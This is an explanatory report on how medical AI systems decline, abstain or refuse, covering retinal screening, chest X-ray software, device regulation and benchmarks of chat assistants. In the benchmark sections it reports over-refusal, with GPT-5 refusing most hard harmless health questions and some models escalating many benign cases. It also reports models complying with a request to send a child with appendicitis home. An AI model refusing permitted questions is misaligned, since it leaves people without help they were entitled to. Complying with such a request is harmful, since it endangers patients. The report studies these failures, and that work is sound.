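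*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how nurses at eleven Thai clinics worked with the system. MIT Technology Review reported that the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected photos had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing photos to get them accepted. They were especially frustrated when they saw no sign of disease in a rejected photo and thought the extra appointment unnecessary.

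Before the clinics used the system, nurses emailed normal-looking photos to an ophthalmologist, who usually replied within one or two weeks. The clinics could have kept doing this for photos the software rejected, since a specialist may be able to read an image that falls below the software's quality threshold. Patients would then have had to travel only if the specialist could not read the photo or saw disease in it.

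*Reliable AI System for DR Screening*, by Seminara, summarises a review of 1,052 patients whom the Mayo Clinic in the United States screened with IDx-DR over 18 months. If the first photos were unreadable, staff normally gave the patient eye drops to widen the pupils and took new photos. The summary calls this "reflex dilation", and it resembles a laboratory's reflex test.

| Step | Patients | Readable | Still without a result |
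|---|---|---|---|
| Photos without drops | 1,052 | 580 (55%) | 472 |
| New photos after drops | 440 | 385 (88%) | 55 |
| No drops given | 32 | None | 32 |

In the end, 965 patients (92%) had a result from the software and 87 did not. About 93% of those with unreadable first photos had the second step, roughly twice the share of women at NYU Langone who had timely follow-up after an unsatisfactory Pap test. A likely reason is that the Mayo patients were still at the clinic. Without drops, the software could read the photos of 62% of patients under 70 but only 31% of older patients.

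Even a fairly low rate of unreadable photos can account for a large share of referrals. The software classed 138 of the Mayo patients as positive. If the 87 without a result also went to an eye specialist, they would make up 39% of the referrals. People also checked all the photos at Mayo, so some of these 87 patients may have had an answer without a further visit. *A 15 month experience with a primary care-based telemedicine screening program* describes another US programme, which relied entirely on human readers. Only 67% of its photos were readable, and 55% of its referrals happened because a reader could not assess at least one eye.

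Who takes the photo also matters. MDedge describes a comparison in which 42.5% of retinal photos taken by medical assistants in primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% of those taken by a trained photographer in specialty clinics. The two groups of patients probably also differed, so training may not explain the whole gap.

### Why the English evaluation counted failures as positive

In England's national diabetic eye screening programme, staff widen every patient's pupils before taking photos, and up to three people grade the photos. In *Prospective evaluation of an artificial intelligence-enabled algorithm for automated diabetic retinopathy screening*, Heydon, Egan and colleagues ran another system, EyeArt, on 30,405 screening episodes from three areas. They wanted to know whether software could pick out the low-risk cases so that human graders could concentrate on the rest.

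EyeArt's results therefore had only two categories. If the software could not assess the images, the researchers counted the episode as positive, because a person would have to look at the images anyway. On this basis, EyeArt classed 15,091 episodes as positive, so it would have removed about half of the graders' work. These positives included all 462 cases of the two most severe grades of retinopathy.

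Grouping technical failures with suspected disease in the results tables is right for estimating workload, but it doesn't show how often the software failed. The two may also need different follow-up. Someone with a cataract needs an examination with a slit lamp, a microscope with a narrow beam of light, while someone with advanced retinopathy may need prompt treatment. A human grader makes that distinction in the English programme.

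In the evaluation, EyeArt also gave some answers when it probably should not have. Human graders had judged 739 episodes (2.4%) ungradable, and EyeArt classed 78 of these as negative. Patients in England with ungradable photos normally have a slit-lamp examination, which a negative result from the software could have denied them. Heydon and colleagues counted ungradable photos among the cases that needed referral, so these 78 were among the 95 cases that EyeArt missed, and its sensitivity was 95.7%. For cases with visible disease alone, its sensitivity was 98.8%.

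*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues) later compared eight systems on about 200,000 screening visits in London and again counted failures as positive. Among people with no visible retinopathy, the share with a positive result ranged from 4.3% to 61.4% across the systems. A high figure could mean that a system classified healthy retinas as diseased or that it often could not read the photos. Either way, the health service would have about the same amount of extra grading, but the manufacturer would have a different fault to fix.

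England does not yet use the software for this job. The UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), an external review, assesses a proposal to replace the first human grader with software and send positive and ungradable images, plus a random 10% of negative ones, to a person. The review found some systems accurate enough to test in the health service, but it found no suitable evidence on cost-effectiveness and too little on the effects on patients and staff. Scotland already uses software for the first sorting, and people grade the images it cannot read.

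### Software that reports only normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022. It can issue a final report on a chest X-ray without a radiologist only when it is highly confident that the image is normal. All other images go to a radiologist, including those with an obvious tumour. ChestLink uses only the lower of the two cut-offs in Chow's rule, so it never answers "disease".

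*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested the software on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. The software classed 130 of them (8.5%) as normal with high confidence. Specialists who reviewed the images agreed on 120 of those and found something abnormal in the other ten, one of which was critical. The software's sensitivity for abnormal X-rays was 99.1%, compared with 72.3% for the radiologists' original reports. That comparison may be unfair because radiologists sometimes leave minor or long-standing findings out of their reports.

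Coverage of 8.5% still saves some work here, though it would be useless in most products. Declining has very little downside, because a radiologist would have read the X-ray anyway and the patient does not have to do anything. Whenever the device declines, it defers to a named service that already has the image. A chat assistant with the same coverage would leave more than nine in ten users to find help themselves.

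### Do these rules reach chat assistants?

In the United States, a product is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from this definition. One condition is that the software does not analyse medical images, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Another is that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). When an assistant advises patients directly, no professional does this review. CITI Program, a training provider, therefore describes decision support for patients and caregivers as generally "device territory".

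On 6 January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on decision support and said it would ease enforcement for certain software that gives a health professional a single recommendation, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). It revised its policy on wellness products the same day. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that software is not a device if it only encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with disease. A chatbot that suggests a regular bedtime would not be a device, but one that assesses whether poor sleep is a symptom of depression probably would be. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that neither FDA document specifically mentions AI.

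Whether a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a medical device therefore depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. A company that offers an assistant for all kinds of questions, and does not promote it for diagnosis, can argue that it has not made a medical device. A disclaimer alone is not enough to establish this, because FDA can also consider advertising and other evidence of intended use. The company's argument gets weaker the more it promotes a health feature for interpreting symptoms or test results.

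FDA is considering new rules for devices that use generative AI, the kind of AI behind chat assistants. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper and invited comments until 19 October. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) stresses that the discussion paper changes no policy and is not draft guidance. The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

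FDA's paper proposes to rank risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of an incorrect output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It is unclear where declining to answer belongs on this scale, because "I cannot assess this" may correctly describe the system and still delay treatment. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. That monitoring could include how often a device declines to answer. But the paper concerns medical devices, and the Chamber asks FDA to make clear that software outside the legal definition of a device remains outside the framework.

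The European Union's Medical Device Regulation also relies on the maker's intended purpose, and its preamble excludes general-purpose and wellbeing software. It is stricter than US law about tools for doctors. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally needs an assessment by an outside body, even if the doctor can check its reasoning. The instructions for devices meant for laypeople must explain when to consult a health professional.

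The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties, such as telling users about accuracy and known limitations, for AI devices that need an outside assessment. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to start in August 2027, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The Act requires chat assistants outside the device rules to make clear that the user is dealing with an AI, but it does not require them to publish how often they decline medical questions.

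| Product | US device law | EU device law |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal screening software | Covered | Covered |
| App sold to the public for checking moles | Covered | Covered |
| Tool that advises doctors, who can check its reasoning | Outside if it meets all the conditions | Usually covered |
| Lifestyle coach unrelated to disease | Outside | Outside |
| General chat assistant not intended for medical use | Usually outside | Usually outside |

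Device law does not require makers of products it doesn't cover to measure or report how often those products decline to answer. Even for products it covers, there is no general duty to publish that rate. FDA's requirement to summarise performance for each output comes from its rule for retinal diagnostic software, and other types of device may have different conditions.

This arrangement may even encourage refusals. A company that wants to keep its assistant outside device law has a reason to make it refuse to diagnose, since refusals support the claim that diagnosis is not its purpose. If the woman with the changing mole used an app sold for checking moles, a regulator could ask the maker how many photos the app rejects and what it tells those users to do next. If she sent the same photo to a general assistant, the company would probably not have to answer either question.

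## How often do AI health assistants decline, and in the right cases?

Makers of general chat assistants rarely have to publish how often their products decline medical questions, so most figures come from outside researchers. An assistant under-declines when it gives a judgement without enough evidence, and over-declines when it withholds an answer it could safely have given. We can't detect either error from the decline rate alone, because we also need to know which questions the assistant declined.

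### What OpenAI tells its models to do

OpenAI's approach has shifted from refusing risky questions towards answering them within limits. In 2025 its researchers described a training method called safe completion, which Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Health-ORSC-Bench*. The model learns to answer harmless questions directly and to refuse harmful ones while suggesting a better alternative. If the information could be used for either harmless or harmful purposes, the model gives general guidance without the details that would make harm easy. The training reward is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, so a safe but unhelpful reply receives little reward.

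In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT that can use a person's medical records. OpenAI said it "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026), but also designed it to advise on "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", as quoted by a peer reviewer of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). The limit and the design are compatible, because an assistant can advise someone to see a doctor without naming a disease.

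OpenAI's usage policies, which restrict tailored medical advice in other companies' products, don't specify how confident a model must be before it answers, so researchers have to test models to find their thresholds.

### Exam questions with something missing

Most tests of abstention take multiple-choice questions from medical exams and remove part of each one. Machcha and colleagues, who used conformal prediction to measure uncertainty, built a benchmark called MedAbstain from about 2,000 such questions. They had a language model find and delete the most important fact in each question. They then compared responses to the complete and incomplete questions, with and without an option to abstain.

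Adding an explicit option to abstain raised the models' uncertainty far more than deleting the fact did. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning barely changed how often models abstained. A developer who wants a model to abstain should therefore start by giving it that option.

A model can abstain more often without abstaining in the right cases. On questions from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B abstained 66% of the time when the key fact was missing, but also 56% of the time when it was there. When it was allowed to abstain, its accuracy on complete questions fell from 46% to 25%. GPT-4.1 never abstained on the same questions. It picked the right answer 65% of the time without the key fact, compared with 82% with it, so its guesses were usually right. The instructions also encouraged guessing, because they said that one answer was correct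 and that the models should make their "best effort" to select it.

Machcha and colleagues also put 49 incomplete questions to Qwen models and asked people whether a clinician would hold back on each one. The judges thought so for 38. The models abstained on five of those 38 and on two of the other 11. Five of the seven abstentions (71%) were therefore appropriate, but 38 of the 49 questions (78%) called for abstention. As a test for questions that call for abstention, the models had a sensitivity of 13% and a specificity of 82%, which gives a likelihood ratio below 1. Seven abstentions are too few to settle much, but they give no sign that the models picked the right cases.

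Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, removed the correct answer from multiple-choice questions, so that abstaining was the only right choice. Their benchmark, MedQAbstain, presents "I abstain" as a safety-critical decision with consequences for a patient. Leading models rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question and showed only the options. A lack of medical knowledge can't explain this last result, because nobody could answer a question they hadn't seen. The models may have answered as if one of the options had to be right, as is nearly always the case in an exam.

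### "None of the above" and "I don't know"

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, also removed the correct answer, but they varied the wording of the option to abstain. They tested 15 open models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on three sets of questions. In the most realistic set, drawn from the JAMA family of medical journals, each question described a difficult case and asked what to do next. GPT-5.2 abstained on just over half of these questions when the option read "None of the above", on 25% when it read "I don't know" and on 20% when it read "I need assistance". It chose a wrong answer on the rest.

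These phrases mean different things. "None of the above" means that every option has been ruled out, much like a negative result for each disease the laboratory tested for. "I don't know" is closer to an inconclusive result, and "I need assistance" to a deferral. But the experiment offered only one phrase at a time, so a model that could reject the wrong answers under one wording should have rejected them under the others, even if "none of the above" fits somewhat better once every option has been ruled out.

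Guo and colleagues then offered the models both "None of the above" and "I don't know" as options. On average, the models chose "I don't know" in 5% to 9% of cases, depending on the question set, and a wrong answer in 52% to 71%. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time, but listing the option also changed its other choices. When it reasoned step by step, its rate of wrong answers rose by 7% on one set and fell by 6% on another. It answered only 400 questions from each set, so chance may explain part of these changes.

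Guo and colleagues use the term "humility deficit" for the gap between how often a model finds the right answer when it is present and how often it abstains when the right answer is absent. This gap generally grew with model size. It can widen because accuracy improves while abstention stays the same, so larger models are not necessarily less cautious. But the trend does mean that developers can't rely on a more knowledgeable model to be better at abstaining.

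### From exam questions to conversations

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested five models on multiple-choice exam questions, half of which had no correct option. They also used open-ended questions, which are closer to how people describe symptoms to a chat assistant because they don't include a list of possible answers. Some were ordinary health questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. The others were requests that physicians had designed to trip models up.

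The table shows how often each model answered when it should have abstained, asked a question, sent the person to a clinician or refused. The second figure in each pair is the rate after the researchers added a safety prompt, an instruction to do those things where appropriate.

| Model | Exam questions with no correct option | Ordinary health questions | Requests designed to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
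| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |

An assistant's results on exam questions are a poor guide to how it handles other requests. Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on the exam questions but best on the misleading requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the exam questions but came fourth out of five on ordinary health questions. A buyer who relied on scores from a multiple-choice abstention test could easily choose the wrong assistant.

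The models also answered some of the ordinary questions that they should have declined. When a question lacked important details, they answered inappropriately in 5% to 36% of cases if it contained signs of an emergency, and in 73% to 96% if it seemed harmless. They were evidently much better at recognising danger than at noticing that they didn't know enough.

It is less clear how much harm this does. In one example, a patient mentioned recurrent hand tremors with little context. Grok 3 listed possible causes and offered interim advice before recommending follow-up care, and the reply scored 0.08 out of 1. With the safety prompt, it mentioned the causes briefly, put more weight on seeing a clinician and explained when to seek emergency care. That reply scored 0.75. Many users would have found the first reply useful too, and language models did the scoring, so some of these failures may be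 matters of taste.

The misleading requests produced clearer errors. One described a five-year-old with classic signs of appendicitis and asked for notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied even with the safety prompt, while Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. But this request was phrased as a doctor's instruction, and members of the public would rarely ask for anything like it.

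The safety prompt caused little unnecessary declining in most of the models. When a direct answer was appropriate, the models asked for more information or referred the person elsewhere in about 3.5% of cases, with or without the prompt. On exam questions that had a correct option, four models lost an average of one percentage point of accuracy, while Grok 3, whose error rate fell the most, lost more.

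### Refusing harmless questions

Health-ORSC-Bench tests for the opposite error, declining harmless questions. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,306 harmful health requests on subjects such as drug abuse, self-harm and unqualified medical advice, and had a language model rewrite them as harmless questions on the same subjects. They kept the 31,920 questions that at least four of seven automatic moderators classified as safe, and put them to 30 models.

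The most widely quoted results come from the hardest 1,000 questions. Refusal rates on these were 67% for GPT-5, 50% for Claude Opus 4.1, 48% for GPT-4.1 and 47% for Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B refused 81%, while three of Alibaba's Qwen models refused almost none.

GPT-5's refusal rate of two-thirds applies to the hard set, not to health questions in general. A question qualified for that set only if at least ten of the same 30 models had refused it, so the average refusal rate had to be at least a third. The set also makes up only about 3% of the benchmark, which contains only questions that resemble harmful ones. Up to three of the seven moderators may have objected to any given question, so some of the refusals may have been reasonable. The comparison between models is more informative. Refusal rates on identical questions ranged from near 0% to 81%, which shows that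 developers have set very different thresholds for refusing.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models refuse more often, but their results are mixed. GPT-5 refused less often than the smaller GPT-5 mini, and Llama 3.3 70B refused less often than Llama 3.1 8B. Developers' training choices seem to matter more than model size.

Models from the same company can decline too rarely or too often. GPT-5.2 almost never chose "I don't know" when it was wrong, which is an error of abstention, where the model doesn't detect its own uncertainty. GPT-5 refused many harmless questions that merely sounded dangerous, an error of refusal caused by applying a rule too broadly. Making a model more cautious in general could reduce the first kind of error but increase the second.

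### Did ChatGPT Health miss half of all emergencies?

More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI figures in Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026). Two days after ChatGPT Health opened, Ramaswamy and colleagues began testing whether it sent people to a doctor with the right urgency. Their study appeared in Nature Medicine in February and drew wide coverage for finding that the system under-triaged 52% of emergencies, advising less urgent care than the patient needed.

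The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with measurements such as blood test results and one without. Three physicians decided how urgently each patient needed care. The team then varied the patient's race and gender, whether the message included a misleading hint about how serious the problem was, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. This produced 16 variants of each version and 960 responses in total. Half of the cases had a single correct level of urgency, and the table shows the results for those.

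| Correct advice | Responses | Not urgent enough | Correct | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | – | 35% | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 6% | 93% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 1% | 77% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 52% | 48% | – |

The bottom row is based on only two scenarios. ChatGPT Health under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. During peer review, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. The system sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses to these.

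Across all six scenarios, the system under-triaged in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. Both this figure and the 52% depend on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither estimates how often the system misses emergencies in ordinary use. The system recognised emergencies with unmistakable signs but underestimated the urgency when patients were still getting worse. In the asthma case, it repeatedly treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, although the blood tests and breathing measurements indicated impending respiratory failure.

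In the cases with one correct answer, the advice was more often too urgent (119 responses) than not urgent enough (43). Some of this caution is easy to defend. In one scenario where the correct answer was "monitor at home", a young adult had bright red rectal bleeding, and the system recommended seeing a doctor in 31 of 32 responses. Sending the patient to a doctor is probably the better error if a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary appointment.

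One scenario was a growing mole. ChatGPT Health correctly advised seeing a doctor within weeks in 31 of 32 responses, and recommended care too urgently in the other. The system worked from a written description, so this result doesn't measure its ability to read a photo. But it shows that a product not intended for diagnosis can still answer the question that the woman with the changing mole asked.

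The study also directly tested one kind of deferral, a message in ChatGPT Health that directs people with suicidal thoughts to crisis support. In seven scenarios involving such thoughts, the crisis message appeared in 41 of 224 responses. For a patient who had identified a method, it appeared all 16 times when the prompt contained only symptoms and never when the prompt also contained normal-looking details such as laboratory results. For a patient whose antidepressant had failed, it appeared more often with those details than without them. A safeguard that depends on irrelevant details will miss people it should reach, and better wording would not help them.

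OpenAI welcomed independent research but told Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that it continually updates the model. The objection about typical use has some force, because the prompt required the system to give its recommendation as a single letter even if it would normally ask a question first. The study therefore could not measure how often ChatGPT Health asks for more information or declines.

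When a reviewer raised a similar objection, Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that real users' messages are often incomplete, so performance in practice was unlikely to be better. An earlier trial supports their reply. As Ranji notes in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, chatbots that gave accurate advice on their own did much worse when members of the public supplied the information. However, an assistant in a real conversation can ask for missing information.

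### The same cases in other formats

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the 60 original cases. They changed the wording of the case, the form of the reply, or both. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it was not available in Australia, where they work.

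| Wording of the case | Form of the reply | Acceptable advice, all cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 82% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 81% | 35% |
| Like a patient's message | Free text | 79% | 50% |
| Like a patient's message | Letter only | 84% | 21% |

Accuracy across all cases barely changed, but the under-triage rate for the two emergencies ranged from 17% to 50%. Every free-text reply counted as under-triage advised care within a day or two. For suspected ketoacidosis without blood results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately and be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The scoring had no category for such a plan, so the judges often marked it as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours".

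Of all the free-text replies to patient-style messages, 60% made urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report, and 37% asked at least one question. This resembles a laboratory's reflex test, except that the patient has to take the second measurement and act on it. A doctor who reviewed 23 of the replies considered 20 safe, but patients who have no ketone strips, or are too unwell to use them, may be unable to follow a plan that depends on them.

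The format can't explain all of ChatGPT Health's errors. When the asthma case included measurements, the six other models recommended the emergency department in all 12 runs of the original prompt. ChatGPT Health did so in 3 of 16 responses. Some of the prompt variants it received included misleading hints and obstacles to care that Fraile Navarro and colleagues left out, but it also answered the plain version incorrectly. The study log lists GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, as the model behind ChatGPT Health at the time, which may partly explain its worse results.

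Free text can also make models look better. In a separate experiment with a different asthma case, three models recommended emergency care in at most 6 of 25 replies when they had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when they could write freely. A model's under-triage rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers asked the question.

### Newer models

Developers have already replaced most of the models in these studies. *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), a benchmark from the clinical software company Cortico, includes several newer ones. Each model receives a summary of a synthetic patient's symptoms and history and can flag a dangerous condition, which counts as escalating the case to a clinician for urgent tests or referral. Cortico scored 20 models on 640 serious cases and 260 benign ones. The table shows six of the models.

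| Model | Serious cases missed | Benign cases escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.0% | 29.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.2% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0% | 40.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0% | 16.9% |

The newer OpenAI models are less over-cautious than GPT-5.2, raising fewer false alarms while missing about as many serious cases. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, raises the fewest false alarms of the six models but misses far more serious cases than the others.

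Even the lowest false-alarm rates would produce many false alarms in ordinary use, where most patients have nothing serious. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 users had a dangerous condition. Given its error rates, Claude Opus 5.5 would flag 49 of them and miss one, but it would also flag 263 of the other 950. About one flag in six would be correct. That may be acceptable if the next step is a quick examination, but not if it is a night in the emergency department.

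Cortico set aside cases whose right answer could not be known from the summary. This makes the scoring fairer, but these are the cases in which an assistant most needs to ask or abstain. Leaving them out is like dropping the inconclusive results from a study of a laboratory test. In an audit of an earlier set of cases, reviewers judged 27% of the models' answers unsafe in the cases that Cortico would now set aside, compared with 15% in those it would keep. The reviewers were AI systems, including some of the models in the ranking, so clinicians need to confirm that comparison.

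A recent X-ray test did let models answer "I don't know". The Decoder reports that this answer scored zero, while a confident correct answer earned full points and a confident wrong one lost the same number. Radiologists beat every model on this measure, including GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. The scoring is close to the penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed for AI tests in general, and it rewards a model for recognising which images it can't read.

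### Asking before declining

When information is missing, asking a good question is often better than declining to answer. If someone with chest pain hasn't mentioned their age or how long the pain has lasted, the assistant can find out in one message. Models that rarely ask such questions can learn to ask them. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes a framework for clinical AI that raised one model's rate of appropriate clarifying questions from less than 8% to 97%, and another's from zero to about 74%.

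Asking too many questions could also be a problem. A model in Yang and Wu's experiment often kept asking when it already had all the evidence. Someone in an emergency may lose time answering questions, so an assistant should give urgent advice first if the symptoms already justify it.

Researchers would need conversations with more than one turn to test properly whether a model that asks a question uses the answer well. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's answers in advance, so that every model that asks about a fever or a glucose reading gets the same reply, and then scoring the advice at the end of the conversation. They call this the most important missing experiment in the field.

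## How should a decline be worded?

Sometimes an assistant has asked every useful question and still can't give the judgement the user wanted. The user then has only the wording of the reply to go on. Patients with inconclusive test results have long been in a similar position, and they misread those results as better or worse news than they are.

### How patients read unclear results

Some of the clearest examples come from genetic variants whose effect nobody yet knows. *Communication about genetic testing with breast and ovarian cancer patients*, a review of earlier research, describes a study of 17 patients with such a variant. They recalled that the result was uninformative, yet 77% interpreted the variant as harmful, and half of those had surgery within a year to reduce their cancer risk. In another study in the review, some patients took an uncertain variant as good news and felt relieved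 or even elated.

The surgery may not have been the patients' mistake alone, since many breast surgeons in Kurian and colleagues' survey also managed uncertain variants as if they were harmful. Still, most specialists seem to understand the reports. *Understanding of BRCA VUS genetic results by breast cancer specialists* describes how 155 of them interpreted a report on an uncertain BRCA2 variant. About 84% chose the correct reading and nobody called the variant definitely harmful, but 14% overall, and 21% of surgeons, said they didn't know what the report meant.

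People with suspected Lynch syndrome get a different kind of unclear result. Their tumours show signs of an inherited tendency to cancer, but a genetic test does not find the variant responsible. *Heterogeneity in the psychosocial and behavioral responses* cites a study of bowel cancer patients in which 41% understood this result as negative or uncertain and 37% as positive. About a third of participants also had an uncertain variant, which may explain some of the disagreement. In *Left in limbo*, an interview study, five patients wrongly concluded that they could not have a hereditary risk.

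These patients acted more on the advice they received than on their own reading of the result. The first of these two studies was of women with womb cancer, and almost all of them followed the screening advice, whatever they thought the result meant. Most also told close relatives about the result, but few passed on advice about screening, mainly because nobody had given them any to pass on. *Left in limbo* likewise found, through interviews, that professionals' advice determined how patients managed their risk. Both studies were small, and their participants already had cancer, which may have made them unusually willing to follow advice. Still, the studies suggest that a clear instruction can protect someone who misunderstands the result.

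### Does announcing a deferral change the next decision?

Designers of systems that pass hard cases to a person often assume that the system won't affect how well the person decides. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this with wildlife camera photos in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. They showed 198 people 80 photos on which a model had deferred, and asked whether each photo contained an animal.

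With no message about the model, people were right 58.4% of the time. When they saw a message that the model had deferred, they were right 61.9% of the time, perhaps because they realised the photo was difficult and examined it more carefully. Showing the model's guess made them less accurate. On photos that the model had misjudged, people who saw only its guess were right 41.9% of the time, worse than a coin toss. A system that is too unsure to answer may therefore do harm by adding its best guess.

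A medical experiment had a less encouraging result. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 US clinicians to treat hospital patients who were short of breath because of pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. Software estimated how likely each condition was. One group of clinicians saw all the estimates. For the other group, the software withheld estimates that were likely to mislead and displayed the message "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers only decisions where the software's estimate was likely to be wrong.

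| What the clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The misleading estimates | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the model deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the misleading estimates prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The difference in overall accuracy between the first and last rows may be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant.

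Before they started, the clinicians in the deferral group had to confirm that a deferral was not an opinion about the patient. Some may still have taken the missing estimate as a sign that the condition was absent. The estimates still displayed for the other conditions may also have drawn attention away from the omitted condition. The missed-treatment rate rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision software and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to compare these groups reliably.

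An assistant could distract a user in the same way by declining to judge a mole and then writing three paragraphs about sunscreen. The user would probably be even less prepared than these clinicians to notice what was missing.

### When a chatbot says it is unsure

An assistant can also answer while admitting that it may be wrong. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Some participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that included first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…". Those participants agreed with the system less often than people who saw no such phrases, and they got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its errors. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but…" had a weaker effect that may be due to chance. This doesn't prove that first-person wording is better,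 but it gives developers no reason to prefer impersonal wording.

More detail about uncertainty did not make people more careful in an experiment by Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 2026). They gave 192 people medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. People agreed with the AI more often when the display highlighted individual words according to the model's uncertainty, and they checked fewer outside sources when it broke the uncertainty down by reasoning step. No display reliably improved their accuracy. A decline should probably include only the details that affect what the user does next.

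In both experiments the system always gave an answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, compared right answers, wrong answers and declines. In February 2026 they showed 599 people in the United States replies to 18 general questions, some of them about health. The system declined to answer none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. People rated wrong answers as less accurate than right ones and were less satisfied with them, but they were least satisfied with declines.

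Giving a reason for declining helped when declines were rare. In the groups with two declines, adding that the system had found too little information, or conflicting information, raised satisfaction with the declines from 1.23 to 1.91 on a scale of 1 to 5. With four declines, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 was small enough to be due to chance. Good wording may therefore help little when an assistant declines too often. Participants also did not rate the system's other answers as more accurate when it sometimes declined.

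These declines offered no next step, and participants had no personal stake in the questions, so the experiment didn't test a helpful medical decline. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of safety. But the results show what could happen if a company tuned its assistant to please users. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar bias towards text that expressed no uncertainty in the human ratings that developers use for training.

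Users may find a decline easier to accept if it ends with something they can do. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), a study in urban India, participants expected medical advice to lead to an intervention, such as a prescription. One called a chatbot that recommended rest "too passive". An assistant should not invent a treatment to satisfy this expectation, but it can suggest making an appointment.

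### What users take away from a conversation

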